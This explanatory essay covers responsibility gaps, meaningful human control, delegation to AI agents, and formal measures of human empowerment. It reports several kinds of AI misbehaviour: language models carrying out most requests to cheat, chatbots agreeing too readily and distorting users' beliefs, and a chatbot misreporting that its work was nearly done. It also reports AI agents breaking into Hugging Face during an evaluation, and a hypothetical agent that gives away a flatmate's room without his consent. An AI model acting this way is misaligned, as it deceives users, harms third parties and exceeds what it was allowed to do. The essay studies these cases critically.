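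Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people believe in responsibility gaps because they overlook two possibilities. Some harms are accidents for which nobody deserves blame. In other cases, someone is indirectly to blame, like a drunk driver who can't control his car by the time he crashes but could have chosen not to drive. The person indirectly to blame can also be someone other than the driver, such as a saboteur who tampered with the brakes. They also object to Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. If a machine can't respond to moral reasons, a young child is a better comparison, and we don't think blame is missing when a toddler breaks a vase.

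This removes the gap as they define it, but Sparrow could accept that nobody deserves blame for the bombing and still object that an army shouldn't arrange killings that nobody will have to answer for. Ana's flatmate has a milder version of this complaint. He may accept that nobody wronged him on purpose, but he still needs someone to explain what happened and find him a room.

*Tragic Choices* instead welcomes some responsibility gaps. When every option is terrible, as when a doctor has one ventilator and two dying patients, whoever chooses may feel guilty for years. Letting a machine choose could spare the doctor that guilt. The idea is humane, but the same relief could tempt people to delegate choices they ought to find difficult.

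### Control without steering

Another response is to design systems so that somebody is always answerable. Campaigners and governments worried about autonomous weapons have called for *meaningful human control*, often without explaining what it requires. Having a person present isn't enough, because someone who only presses a button when a light comes on has little control over an attack. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* also notes that people may be unable to supervise systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond their own.

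*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for such control. The first, *tracking*, is that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. One example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The agent that asks for compensation because Ana has a long commute makes the same kind of mistake.

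The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person who designs or uses the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Then the condition isn't met, because nobody in either group satisfies both parts of it.

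Neither condition requires direct control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can control a system from far away and long in advance, and that redesigning the system's surroundings can help keep it under control. For example, a car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control if the car has its own lane.

Tracking resembles Sen's condition for effective freedom, but the reasons tracked needn't be the user's. A driverless car can meet the condition by following traffic rules that legislators chose, whatever its passenger wants. Ana's agent could meet both conditions if it followed its provider's policy of quick buyouts and an engineer there understood the agent and accepted responsibility for it. The engineer would then be answerable for the agent, but Ana would have no more power than before.

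Meaningful human control also doesn't ensure good behaviour. A commander who knows that a weapon can't distinguish soldiers from civilians, and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, still commits a crime while meeting both conditions for such control.

### The control gap

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think that looking for someone to blame distracts from the danger, and that the real problem is a *control gap*, in which the control a machine has falls short of the moral control it should imitate. Their later paper extends the idea to people and organisations. A drunk driver has a control gap because he can't respond to what he sees as well as a driver should. A sober driver who crashes because the sun dazzled her may do as much damage, but she has no control gap and is not to blame.

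The difference lies in the risk each imposes on others. An agent has a control gap if it exposes people to a risk that is morally unacceptable for an agent of its kind, and the acceptable risk may be lower for a machine than for a human. The people who design, build and regulate machines have a duty to close such gaps, and are indirectly to blame for the harm if they don't. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026) likewise treats AI's ethical failures as failures of governance, and places responsibility wholly with people and institutions.

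This lets us identify a control gap before anyone is harmed. If Ana's agent can trade away other people's rooms, the gap exists from the day she installs it. The provider could close it by making the agent get the flatmate's consent first. Deciding which risks are acceptable is harder, and the provider and the flatmate may well disagree.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also address the worry that technology companies have power without responsibility. They reply that people who set up a machine to do wrong so that they can escape the blame are to blame for setting it up. That is right about deliberate schemes, but a company that never plans any harm and profits from not looking closely at what its product does is a harder case. It may be negligent, but several companies can shape one AI agent, so the victim may not be able to find out which of them was at fault.

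### Who gets the credit?

Philosophers who worry about responsibility gaps mostly discuss harm, but their premises also apply to benefits. Matthias counted gratitude and praise, along with resentment and censure, among the ways people hold each other responsible. Sparrow thought his argument about punishing machines also applied to rewarding them. *Owning Decisions* describes accountability as covering both blame and praise, and as usually requiring knowledge and control.

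Suppose on the night Ana's agent gives up the room, it also wins her four months' rent with a legal argument she would never have thought of. If she had too little control to deserve blame for losing the room, she also had too little to deserve credit for winning the money.

Credit and blame can still differ, because carelessness is often enough for blame but doesn't earn praise. If a careful person would have told the agent to leave the flatmate's room alone, Ana is at fault for not doing so. She doesn't deserve praise for the rent just because she didn't stop the agent from winning it. So a user who does almost nothing can be answerable for the harm and deserve little credit for the benefit.

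John Danaher and Sven Nyholm call the missing credit an *achievement gap*. In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), they argue that a good result is a person's achievement only if the person contributed enough to it through effort and skill rather than luck. As machines take over the demanding parts of a job, the results may improve while the worker has less to be proud of. Danaher and Nyholm think this matters because achievement is part of what makes work meaningful.

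An achievement gap need not involve a loss of power. A collector who can afford any painting in the gallery has the power to hang one in her hall, even though she didn't paint it. Similarly, if Ana can reliably get four months' rent by typing one line, she has the power to get it, however little admiration she deserves.

In practice, people's judgments of credit and blame respond to different things. For *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), Brian Earp and colleagues surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants judged someone who had produced beneficial or harmful content without AI, with a standard language model, or with a model personalized on that person's earlier work. They generally gave users more credit for beneficial content if the model was personalized, but personalization didn't significantly change how much they blamed users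 for harmful content, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for harmful content produced with either kind of model than for harmful content produced without AI.

One explanation is that people give credit according to how much of the user's own skill they see in the result, but blame whoever chose to produce it. If so, training the agent on Ana's old letters would increase the credit she gets for its successes without reducing the blame she gets for its failures. The survey can't show whether those judgments are right.

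### What a person could do and what she did

A person can have either power or responsibility without the other. She can have power without using it, whereas responsibility concerns what she did or failed to do and what she could have foreseen.

Suppose Ana could get the landlord to evict her flatmate by typing one sentence to her agent. She never types it, and the agent never raises the subject. She has the power to have him evicted, but she has nothing to be held responsible for.

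Suppose a man leaves his gate open and his dog runs out and bites the postman. He is to blame because he knew the dog might bite. But he had no power to have the postman bitten, since the dog doesn't obey orders and could just as easily have bitten someone else or no one. He did have the power to *prevent* the bite by shutting the gate.

A person is therefore usually to blame for a harm only if she could have prevented it at some point, whereas she has the power to get a result only if she could have produced it. A user who can stop an AI agent but can't steer it is like the man with the gate. If Ana sees a bad deal coming and lets it through, she may be to blame, even though she couldn't have gotten a good one. Giving users a stop button can increase their responsibility much more than their power.

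A company can also face legal claims over acts by its AI that it did not direct. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to an investigation that the evaluator METR published in August. California's suit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

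Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal connection, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and opportunity. A court can therefore make a provider pay for the flatmate's new room, just as it can attribute a contract to a user who didn't expect it, without deciding who is to blame.

### Delegating to avoid blame

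People sometimes hand over a decision to avoid blame for it. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested this in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), with groups of four players. The first player could give everyone five points, or take nine, give nine to the second player and leave one each for the other two. Or he could let the second player choose between these divisions. In some versions of the game, one of the other two players could then pay to take points away from anyone in the group.

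First players who chose the unfair division themselves received most of the punishment. If they let the second player choose, and he chose the unfair division, he received most of it instead. First players also delegated the choice much more often when punishment was possible.

The first player could have guaranteed a fair division. Instead, he gave that power to the second player, who would gain exactly as much from an unfair division as he would, so he could easily guess what might happen. He needed no secret understanding with the second player and couldn't blame the result on agency slack. If indirect blame counts for as much as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think, he was treated too leniently.

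People can also avoid being openly selfish by choosing a delegate who will be selfish for them. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues in which people chose delegates to share out money and tended to pick those who would give away the least. The paper's own result is more encouraging. As its title indicates, delegating to artificial agents fostered prosocial behavior in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Selfishness in that game can hurt everyone, including the selfish player.

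### Asking a machine to cheat

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people delegate to a machine. In the first experiment, 597 Americans each saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every spot reported, whether or not the report was true. Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had to delegate the reports to a simple program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

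| How people made or delegated their reports | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of example reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, regardless of how they could instruct the program, and the results among those who delegated were nearly the same.

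The conditions are not perfectly comparable. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so anyone who moved it even one notch towards profit was classed as a cheat. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of sorting people into groups.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how wrong cheating feels. Someone who writes "if the die shows one, report six" has spelled out a lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a wish for money. Yet turning the dial works at least as well for getting the money. The program followed the setting, and would have reported honestly if the person had chosen accuracy. People could also foresee roughly what they would get. When the researchers asked a separate group to predict what a program would do after learning from each set of examples, the most common answers were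 right.

So these participants had the control and foresight that Matthias thought responsibility required. They didn't choose which rolls to misreport, but that makes little difference to whoever pays the extra cents. If there is a responsibility gap, it arises when a machine does things that its user could neither want nor expect, and in those cases she has little power either.

In a third experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine delegates. They described about a quarter of their instructions as asking for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of delegate. In this die game and a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, the researchers paid people to follow the instructions, but these delegates carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible. Four language models carried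 out about 95 percent of such requests in the die game and about 60 percent in the tax experiment.

Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, so the rates don't show what a current AI agent would do. Köbis and colleagues reduced the cheating most by ending the user's message with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls. General reminders about honesty worked much less well on three of the four models. A provider would therefore have to anticipate each kind of cheating, which is practical for dice but not for everything Ana might ask an agent to do.

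A human delegate who refuses to cheat limits the principal's power, and one who agrees shares the blame. An AI agent that always obeys does neither. If Ana tells it to invent a damp problem and it does, she has more power than she would with a lawyer who refused, and she doesn't share the blame as she would with a lawyer who agreed.

After trying the task both ways, 74 percent of the people in the third experiment said they would rather do it themselves in future. Köbis and colleagues recommend always giving people that option, and avoiding controls that let them claim not to know how the machine would interpret their instructions. Ana's agent could have a slider marked "get me the most money", or it could ask her whether it may offer her flatmate's room. If she says yes, she can't later claim that the agent offered the room without her approval.

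## What do surveys and experiments show about people who delegate?

Suppose Ana lets her AI agent decide what to offer her landlord because she finds the letters tedious, and she can take the task back tomorrow. If an interviewer asks who decides and she truthfully answers that the agent does, the interviewer may wrongly conclude that she has little say over her housing. Development researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed, when they tried to measure the power of people, especially women, in households where somebody else often decides.

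### Who usually decides?

The most common direct question comes from the Demographic and Health Surveys, which ask women who usually makes decisions about their earnings, their husband's earnings, their health care, major purchases, daily purchases and visits to relatives. A woman can name herself, her husband or partner, both of them together, or someone else. Alkire points out that such questions measure control and largely miss what Sen called effective freedom. A woman who answers "my husband" may have no say, or she may be glad not to have to decide.

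Counting what people have can also miss differences in their agency, meaning their ability to act on what they value. Many studies nonetheless treat literacy, land or a radio as signs of agency. Alkire imagines two people with the same land and tools. One loves farming and hopes to die on the farm, while the other wants to play the guitar in the city but stays because of his ageing parents. A survey of their land and tools would give both the same score.

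Ruth Alsop and Nina Heinsohn recommended asking, for every decision that a woman doesn't make alone or jointly, whether she could make it if she wished. Suppose that in each of two villages, 40 women out of 100 say that they decide about major purchases, alone or with their husbands, and 60 say that their husbands decide. The villages are equal by the usual question of who decides. But the follow-up question might show that 50 of the 60 in one village could decide if they wished, compared with 5 of the 60 in the other. Then 90 women in the first village either decide or could, and only 45 in the second.

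The follow-up separates willing delegation from exclusion, but it still doesn't measure effective freedom. It reveals whether a woman could take over, not whether her husband follows her wishes while he is in charge. Four women whose husbands choose the family's fridge could differ in both respects:

| | Could she make the decision if she wished? | Would he have bought a different fridge if she had preferred it? |
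| --- | --- | --- |
| Asha | Yes | Yes |
| Bina | Yes | No, he buys what he likes unless she takes over |
| Chandra | No, he insists on choosing | Yes, he always buys what she would have picked |
| Devi | No | No |

The usual question groups all four together. The follow-up groups Asha with Bina and Chandra with Devi. But by Sen's definition, Asha and Chandra have effective freedom over the fridge, though Pettit would add that Chandra has it only as long as her husband is willing.

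Questions about what the husband would have done are harder to answer than questions about who went to the shop. Alkire notes that measuring effective power requires some ability to predict other people's actions. Chandra may never have wanted a fridge that her husband disliked, so she may not know what he would do. If Asha has never tried to take over, she may be wrong to think she could.

The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which Alkire helped to design, includes a version of the follow-up in its scoring. In the original index, a woman counts as having adequate input into farming decisions if she takes some part in them or feels she could make them if she wanted to. So a woman who leaves the maize to her husband doesn't lose credit if she believes she could take over. This is clearly better than asking only who decides, though the credit is justified only if she is right.

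### Why an average can mislead

Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of ‘Women’s Empowerment’ for Measurement*, argue that combining scores for control and effective freedom would often produce a meaningless result. They distinguish *direct* freedom, which requires a woman to take part in bringing about her own outcomes, from *indirect* freedom, where others can decide on her behalf. People who favour direct freedom worry that relying on others breeds dependence and silences women, while their critics reply that this expects too much self-reliance and reflects a masculine ideal.

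Most help brings some dependence, so the same event can raise a person's score for support and lower her score for independence. Gram and colleagues describe a newly married Nepalese woman who wants to finish her degree and get a job, but worries about having enough time for a child. Her husband proposes that she give up her studies and stay at home. One researcher might record a loss, because he would control her future income, and another a gain, because he would relieve her of a double burden. If her score for independence fell by two points and her score for support rose by two, the average would not change.

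Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one main measure, explaining the values behind it, and using other measures to check how much the conclusion depends on that choice. They cite work on the agriculture index as one example of researchers combining ideas that may be incompatible. Alkire wants surveys to add measures of effective power to their existing measures of control. This is consistent with Gram and colleagues' advice as long as researchers report the two separately.

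Groups require the same care. Gram and colleagues discuss a policy that reserves 1 percent of civil service jobs for local women. Each woman has gained an opportunity, but women as a group have barely more access to government service than before. Adding up individual answers would exaggerate what they can achieve together, as it would for the forty clients who could each get the lawyer's one free afternoon.

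### Bandura's three kinds of agency

Alkire found the most promising measures of effective power in psychology. Albert Bandura studied *perceived efficacy*, which is how confident people are that they can bring something about. One of his practice questions asks people whether they can lift objects of various weights, from 5 pounds to 1,000, and they rate how certain they are. He distinguished three ways in which people pursue what they want:

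- In *personal* agency, they act for themselves.
- In *proxy* agency, they get others who have expertise, influence or power to act for them.
- In *collective* agency, they work with others for something that none of them could achieve separately.

An interviewer could ask Ana how sure she is that she could get three months' rent by different means. She might answer 20 percent if she argued alone, 80 percent if she instructed her AI agent, and 60 percent if she joined with the other tenants in her building. If the interviewer asked only about arguing alone, Ana would seem nearly powerless.

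Bandura thought people use proxies partly because they can't control the institutions that affect them, but also because they don't want the work of learning to do something themselves or the stress and responsibility of being in charge. He treated collective efficacy as a property of the group, because a group can perform better or worse than its members' individual abilities suggest. A team of talented people, for example, may perform badly because they can't work together.

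Proxy agency is close to effective freedom but narrower, because it requires people to get somebody to act. It leaves out Sen's unconscious patient and the tenants' office that helps Ana before she has heard of it. Bandura's questions measure confidence, which can be misplaced. If Ana's agent always pursues buyouts, her 80 percent confidence may be accurate for compensation but much too high for staying in the flat, so an interviewer would have to ask about both.

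### Paying to stay in charge

After the die-rolling experiment, most people said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Some probably wanted to avoid asking a delegate to cheat, but people might also value being in charge for its own sake. If they do, they lose something by delegating even when the delegate does exactly what they want.

In *The Lure of Authority* (2012), Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening tested a version of Aghion and Tirole's model in the laboratory. One player could keep the right to choose a project or give it to a subordinate, and both then chose how much effort to put into finding a good one. Players often kept authority when they would have earned more by delegating it. Those who held authority also put in more effort than was profitable, while many subordinates put in less.

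This doesn't prove that the players enjoyed authority. They may have disliked the risk of relying on someone else, or expected the subordinate to be lazy. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a two-part method to rule out some of these explanations. First, people stated the least effort they would accept from a delegate before handing over a decision. More effort meant a better chance of success, so each answer identified two gambles the person considered equally good, one with control and one without. Then the same people put a price on gambles with the same odds and payoffs but no decision attached.

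Suppose Ana has a 50 percent chance of winning €1,000 if she decides for herself, and would delegate only if her delegate had at least a 60 percent chance of winning it for her. Later she values two lotteries for €1,000 that involve no decision, one with a 50 percent chance at €450 and one with a 60 percent chance at €540. She was willing to give up a gamble worth €90 more to her to keep the decision, so she values the right to decide at €90. Dislike of risk can't explain the difference, because both valuations already reflect it.

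Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of participants valued decision rights beyond what they could earn from them. On average, participants would give up control only for a gamble worth about 17 percent more. *A replication and an extension to team decision making* (Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter, 2023) repeated the experiment and found very similar results for individuals, and no overall difference between individuals and teams.

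Other explanations are still possible. People may think differently about a game with another person than about a list of lotteries, even if the odds are the same. Someone may also feel that her luck is better when she makes the choice, like the gamblers who bet more when they start the bet themselves. She would then be paying for control because she overestimates her chances, rather than because she values control itself.

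*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that compared three possible motives for valuing control over a decision: a desire for independence from others, a desire for power, and a desire for self-reliance. People in both countries placed a significant value on having control, but self-reliance was the only motive that significantly explained it. This fits poorly with the idea that people keep decisions mainly because they enjoy power over others. It also gives little support to the republican idea that people mind being subject to someone else's will, but the games were brief and the stakes small, so players had far less to fear from one another than subjects have from a ruler.

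If people keep control mainly because they want to rely on themselves, they may lose much the same thing by delegating to an AI as to a person. Even so, a 17 percent premium is modest compared with what a good delegate can add. If Ana can win one month's rent alone and four with an AI agent, she would have to value control at three months' rent to refuse its help.

### What people would give to an AI agent

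*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, from booking travel to emotional support. Each person considered one task from each area, which produced 2,601 evaluations. The main question was how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

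| Amount of the task | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

People were most willing to delegate travel and communication. In 25 percent of the answers about communication, they wanted the AI to do the entire task. In the answers about mental health and emotional support, they wanted this 10 percent of the time and wanted the AI to do nothing 32 percent of the time. They trusted a human worker about as much as a team of people and AI (both 3.4 on a five-point scale), and an AI agent alone somewhat less (3.0).

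Wheeler and colleagues then asked everyone who wanted at least some help how the AI should provide it. In 66 percent of the 2,156 answers the researchers could classify, people wanted help, suggestions or explanations, and in 48 percent they wanted the AI to do the task or produce the result itself. About a quarter included both. One person wanted the AI to arrange appointments but to "ask for my approval before confirming". Another wanted an agent to cancel a subscription and then show proof that it had.

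Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an AI does much of the work and humans keep authority over important decisions. But only 8.8 percent of the answers mentioned reviewing, approving, choosing or overriding what the AI did. The people who gave the other answers may still want the final say, since the question was about how the AI should do the task and many may have assumed they could say no. A direct question about who should have the last word might have produced a much higher figure, just as the follow-up question can change the picture of who has power in a household.

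Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor of delegation. Each extra point of trust went with almost half a point more delegation, on a scale from 0 to 4, with other factors held constant. People also wanted to delegate more if they had already used AI for that task or expected to save money. They wanted to delegate slightly less if they worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling, which resembles the desire for self-reliance seen in the laboratory. Concern about privacy made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors.

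These answers measure how much control people want to keep, not how much they would actually keep or whether an AI agent would follow their wishes. The participants were judging imaginary agents, and most already liked AI and knew a good deal about it. Wheeler and colleagues did ask whether the agent might serve its provider's business goals instead of the user's needs. That question is closer to effective freedom, but it also measures what people expect rather than what an agent did.

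### Feeling capable and coming back

Wheeler and colleagues' result on trust seems to conflict with what 51 daily chatbot users told Beacock and colleagues. Many kept using AI after serious errors because they felt it had made them more capable overall. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to make a presentation for investors. It told her several times that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to do it herself. She kept using it. She also credited AI with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult, and the missing presentation mattered little to her by comparison.

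A chatbot gave a medical student named Sal investment advice that included an invented figure. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place", he said. Beacock and colleagues infer that people judge a chatbot more by how capable they feel when using it than by how reliable it is.

Both studies may be right. Sal could check an answer and ignore it, so he could benefit from a chatbot he didn't trust. Someone who lets an AI agent do an entire task has fewer chances to catch its errors, so they need to trust it more. Wheeler and colleagues also measured trust by asking how much people trusted the AI to complete the same task they might delegate, so it's not surprising that the two answers were closely related.

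It is less clear whether feeling capable predicts continued use. Beacock and colleagues interviewed only current users, so they did not hear from people who had stopped using AI, whether or not it had made them feel capable. Many interviewees said they kept using AI because it made them feel more capable, but some felt no gain and carried on. Isaac, a young man in Singapore, often used AI to look things up, but thought it made no difference to the control he had always felt over his life. To find out whether the feeling keeps people using AI, researchers would need to measure it first and then see who was still using AI months later.

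The intensity of the feeling also seemed to depend on people's circumstances. People whose lives were unpredictable, or who had little support, tended to use AI for more sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. Angela, who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends and family, called her chatbot her adviser, nutritionist and "big sister". People with secure lives more often described AI as a useful tool for particular jobs. Those who doubted their own judgment were more likely to defer to the AI and to blame themselves when it failed. Teddy, a more confident user, switched to another chatbot when his usual one got stuck, using a power to exit that a more dependent user might find hard to exercise.

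Someone who feels much more able may therefore have become much more able, or may have had little support to begin with and now depend heavily on one service. Users were often uneasy. Travis, who had AI help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Many users felt more able to shape their own lives but powerless over what AI would do to society.

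Beacock and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or a research partner, call all this *perceived* agency, meaning a person's general sense of what they can do in life. This is broader than the feeling of having caused a particular event. Some participants also described concrete results, such as Charmaine's higher pay, but the researchers could not establish that AI had caused them.

### Delegation that people regret, and delegation that they don't

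Sharma and colleagues studied what people typed to Claude rather than interviewing them. They used AI models to rate the potential for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. When they compared the main model's ratings with human ones, more than 95 percent were within one step on a four-step severity scale.

The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Most often, the AI agreed too readily with what the user already thought. The rate of moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgments or actions was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1 percent in those about software. People therefore seem to be most at risk when what they want is personal and hard for anyone else to check.

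These figures describe *potential* disempowerment, which for actions is close to a measure of lost control. The researchers usually can't see a user's values in a transcript, so they record how much the user delegates. Someone who hands over many personal decisions gets a severe rating for potential disempowerment even if the AI does exactly what she would have chosen, in which case she could have full effective freedom on Sen's definition.

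Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found actions that users seemed to regret in 0.018 percent of conversations, false beliefs that users had adopted or acted on in 0.048 percent, and no confirmed cases of distorted value judgments. These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot. The regretted actions are the study's best evidence of a failure of effective freedom, since the users said that what they had sent did not express what they wanted.

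The researchers separately examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially after May 2025. They could not determine whether the rise came from changes in the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings.

Conversations with signs of regretted actions got fewer approving ratings than average, but those in which users had adopted false beliefs got more. Developers often train AI systems with a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering replies. Using it to select the best of up to 32 replies did not greatly change the share that were disempowering.

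Ratings can therefore reveal a bad delegate only when the user notices what went wrong. If Ana's agent sent the landlord a rude letter, she would probably complain. But if it wrongly told her that he would never let her stay, she might take the buyout and still give the agent a thumbs-up.

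## How do formal measures score power exercised through an AI?

Ratings and survey answers can't reveal a loss of power that users haven't noticed. Some AI researchers instead calculate a person's power from a model of what she could bring about. They hope to use the result as a warning that people are losing control, or even as the aim of an AI system. To calculate Ana's power, they have to decide whether an outcome that her AI agent produces at her request counts as something she can bring about.

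### Influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a general measure of how much influence an animal, person or robot has in *Empowerment* (2005). They noticed that sugar gives more options to a bacterium, status to a chimpanzee and money to a person. In the board game Othello, players usually do better if they keep more moves available. But counting moves isn't enough, because several moves may have the same result.

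Klyubin and his colleagues therefore treated actions as a message that someone sends through the world to their own senses. Imagine a person who is free to perform any sequence of actions of a certain length. Her *empowerment* is the most information about that sequence that could show up in what she perceives afterwards:

empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions A, of the mutual information between A and the later perception S

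The unit of empowerment is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If chance plays no part, Ana's empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results she can tell apart. Four buttons that send four different letters give her 2 bits, and four buttons that all send the same letter give her none. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, explains that the measure covers only potential influence, so her score doesn't depend on whether she presses a button.

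The influence doesn't have to be useful either. Klyubin and colleagues pointed out that an animal living in total darkness would gain empowerment from being able to make a flash it could see, even if the flash did it no good.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly things can go when an AI tries to maximise a person's empowerment. In its example, the AI can help for three steps, either by freeing a board of seven switches unrelated to the four things the person might want, or by locking the board and letting her reach any of the four.

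With the switches, she can flip one of the seven or leave them alone at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, she can reach one of four goals at one of three steps or do nothing, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. The AI frees the switches because they score higher, and she gets nothing she wants. Ana would be in a similar position if her agent let her choose the font and margins of every letter but always offered to give up the flat.

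*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes using empowerment as a training objective for language-model agents that assist people on a realistic coding task.

### Counting goals

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham start from goals instead. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026, they calculate a person's power in two steps. For each goal she might have, her *capability* C is the probability that she would reach it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her *individual power* I combines these capabilities:

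I = log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. A goal can be any condition of the world that somebody might want. The probabilities come from a model of how she would act to reach each goal, including her mistakes.

Sen's capability approach inspired the measure. Like Sen, Heitzig and Potham look at what a person could attain, whether or not she attains it. But they count every possible goal equally to avoid listing the capabilities that matter most, which they consider difficult.

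Heitzig and Potham derive the formulas from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. Capability should depend only on how likely different courses of events are. It should be zero exactly when the person can't reach the goal, 1 when she has already reached it, and less than 1 otherwise, because goals can lose their relevance while she waits. Several formulas satisfy these conditions, and they choose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

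The conditions on individual power are stricter. Renaming the goals shouldn't change a person's power, and neither should adding an impossible goal. Becoming more capable of reaching any goal should increase her power. Delaying everything equally shouldn't change which of two situations gives her more power. If she has power in two unrelated matters, her total power should be the sum of the two amounts, which is why the formula has a logarithm.

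Finally, shifting capability from a less reachable goal to a more reachable one should increase Ana's power. This requires ζ > 1. If Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, she has 1 bit of power. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different outcomes of its own, she can reach any of the four outcomes with probability ½. With ζ = 2, she then has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits.

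Heitzig and Potham prefer ζ = 2 partly because of a symmetry. Someone who can bring about any of *k* outcomes for certain has log₂ *k* bits. If each outcome happens with probability 1/*k* whatever she does, she has minus log₂ *k* bits, as though chance had the power instead. If the same outcome always happens, she has 0 bits. (In the full version of the measure, a person has always reached at least one goal already, so her score can't fall below zero.)

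### Ana's eight goals

Suppose Ana can reach two goals on her own with certainty, and six more through an AI agent that succeeds with probability 0.9. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, her power is log₂(2 + 6 × 0.9²) = log₂ 6.86, or about 2.78 bits.

| Ana's situation | Sum of C² | Power in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI agent | 2 | 1.00 |
| The agent succeeds half the time | 2 + 6 × 0.25 = 3.5 | 1.81 |
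| The agent succeeds nine times in ten | 2 + 6 × 0.81 = 6.86 | 2.78 |
| The agent always succeeds | 2 + 6 × 1 = 8 | 3.00 |

The sum in the middle column is the number of goals she would have to be certain of reaching to have the same power. Six goals that she can reach half the time give her only as much power as one and a half that she is certain to reach.

These figures depend heavily on how we divide up her goals. If the six extra goals were six dates for handing back the keys, she would still have 2.78 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others and suggest a version that takes its goals directly from the possible states of the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI told to maximise the measure could exploit the choice of goals.

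Favoring reliability can also give strange results. Suppose Ana's only possible goals are staying and leaving. A delegate that always ensures that she stays gives her 0 bits, because what she wants makes no difference. One that follows her instructions 80 percent of the time, and otherwise brings about the opposite, gives her log₂(2 × 0.64), or 0.36 bits. That ranking seems right. But if the obedient delegate succeeds only 70 percent of the time, her score drops to −0.03, slightly worse than with the delegate that ignores her. She might reasonably prefer the delegate whose result is certain, but it is hard to see how it gives her more power.

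### Which help counts as hers

Heitzig and Potham's formula deducts nothing for the AI's share of the work. A goal that Ana reaches through the agent with probability 0.9 counts as much as one she reaches alone with probability 0.9. Abizadeh treats help the same way.

As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, however, the calculation varies the person's imagined goal but keeps the AI's policy fixed, so her goal can affect the outcome only through something she does. If Ana can type any of six goals and the agent pursues whichever one she types, the agent raises her capability for all six.

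An outcome that Ana gets without asking raises her capability for that outcome alone. If an office repairs every tenant's boiler automatically, and this doesn't interfere with her two original goals, her score rises from 1 bit to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, even though she can't affect the repair. Brian Barry would call the repair luck, since her decisiveness is zero. If the office instead ends every dispute with a buyout, so that she can reach neither of her original goals, her score falls to 0.

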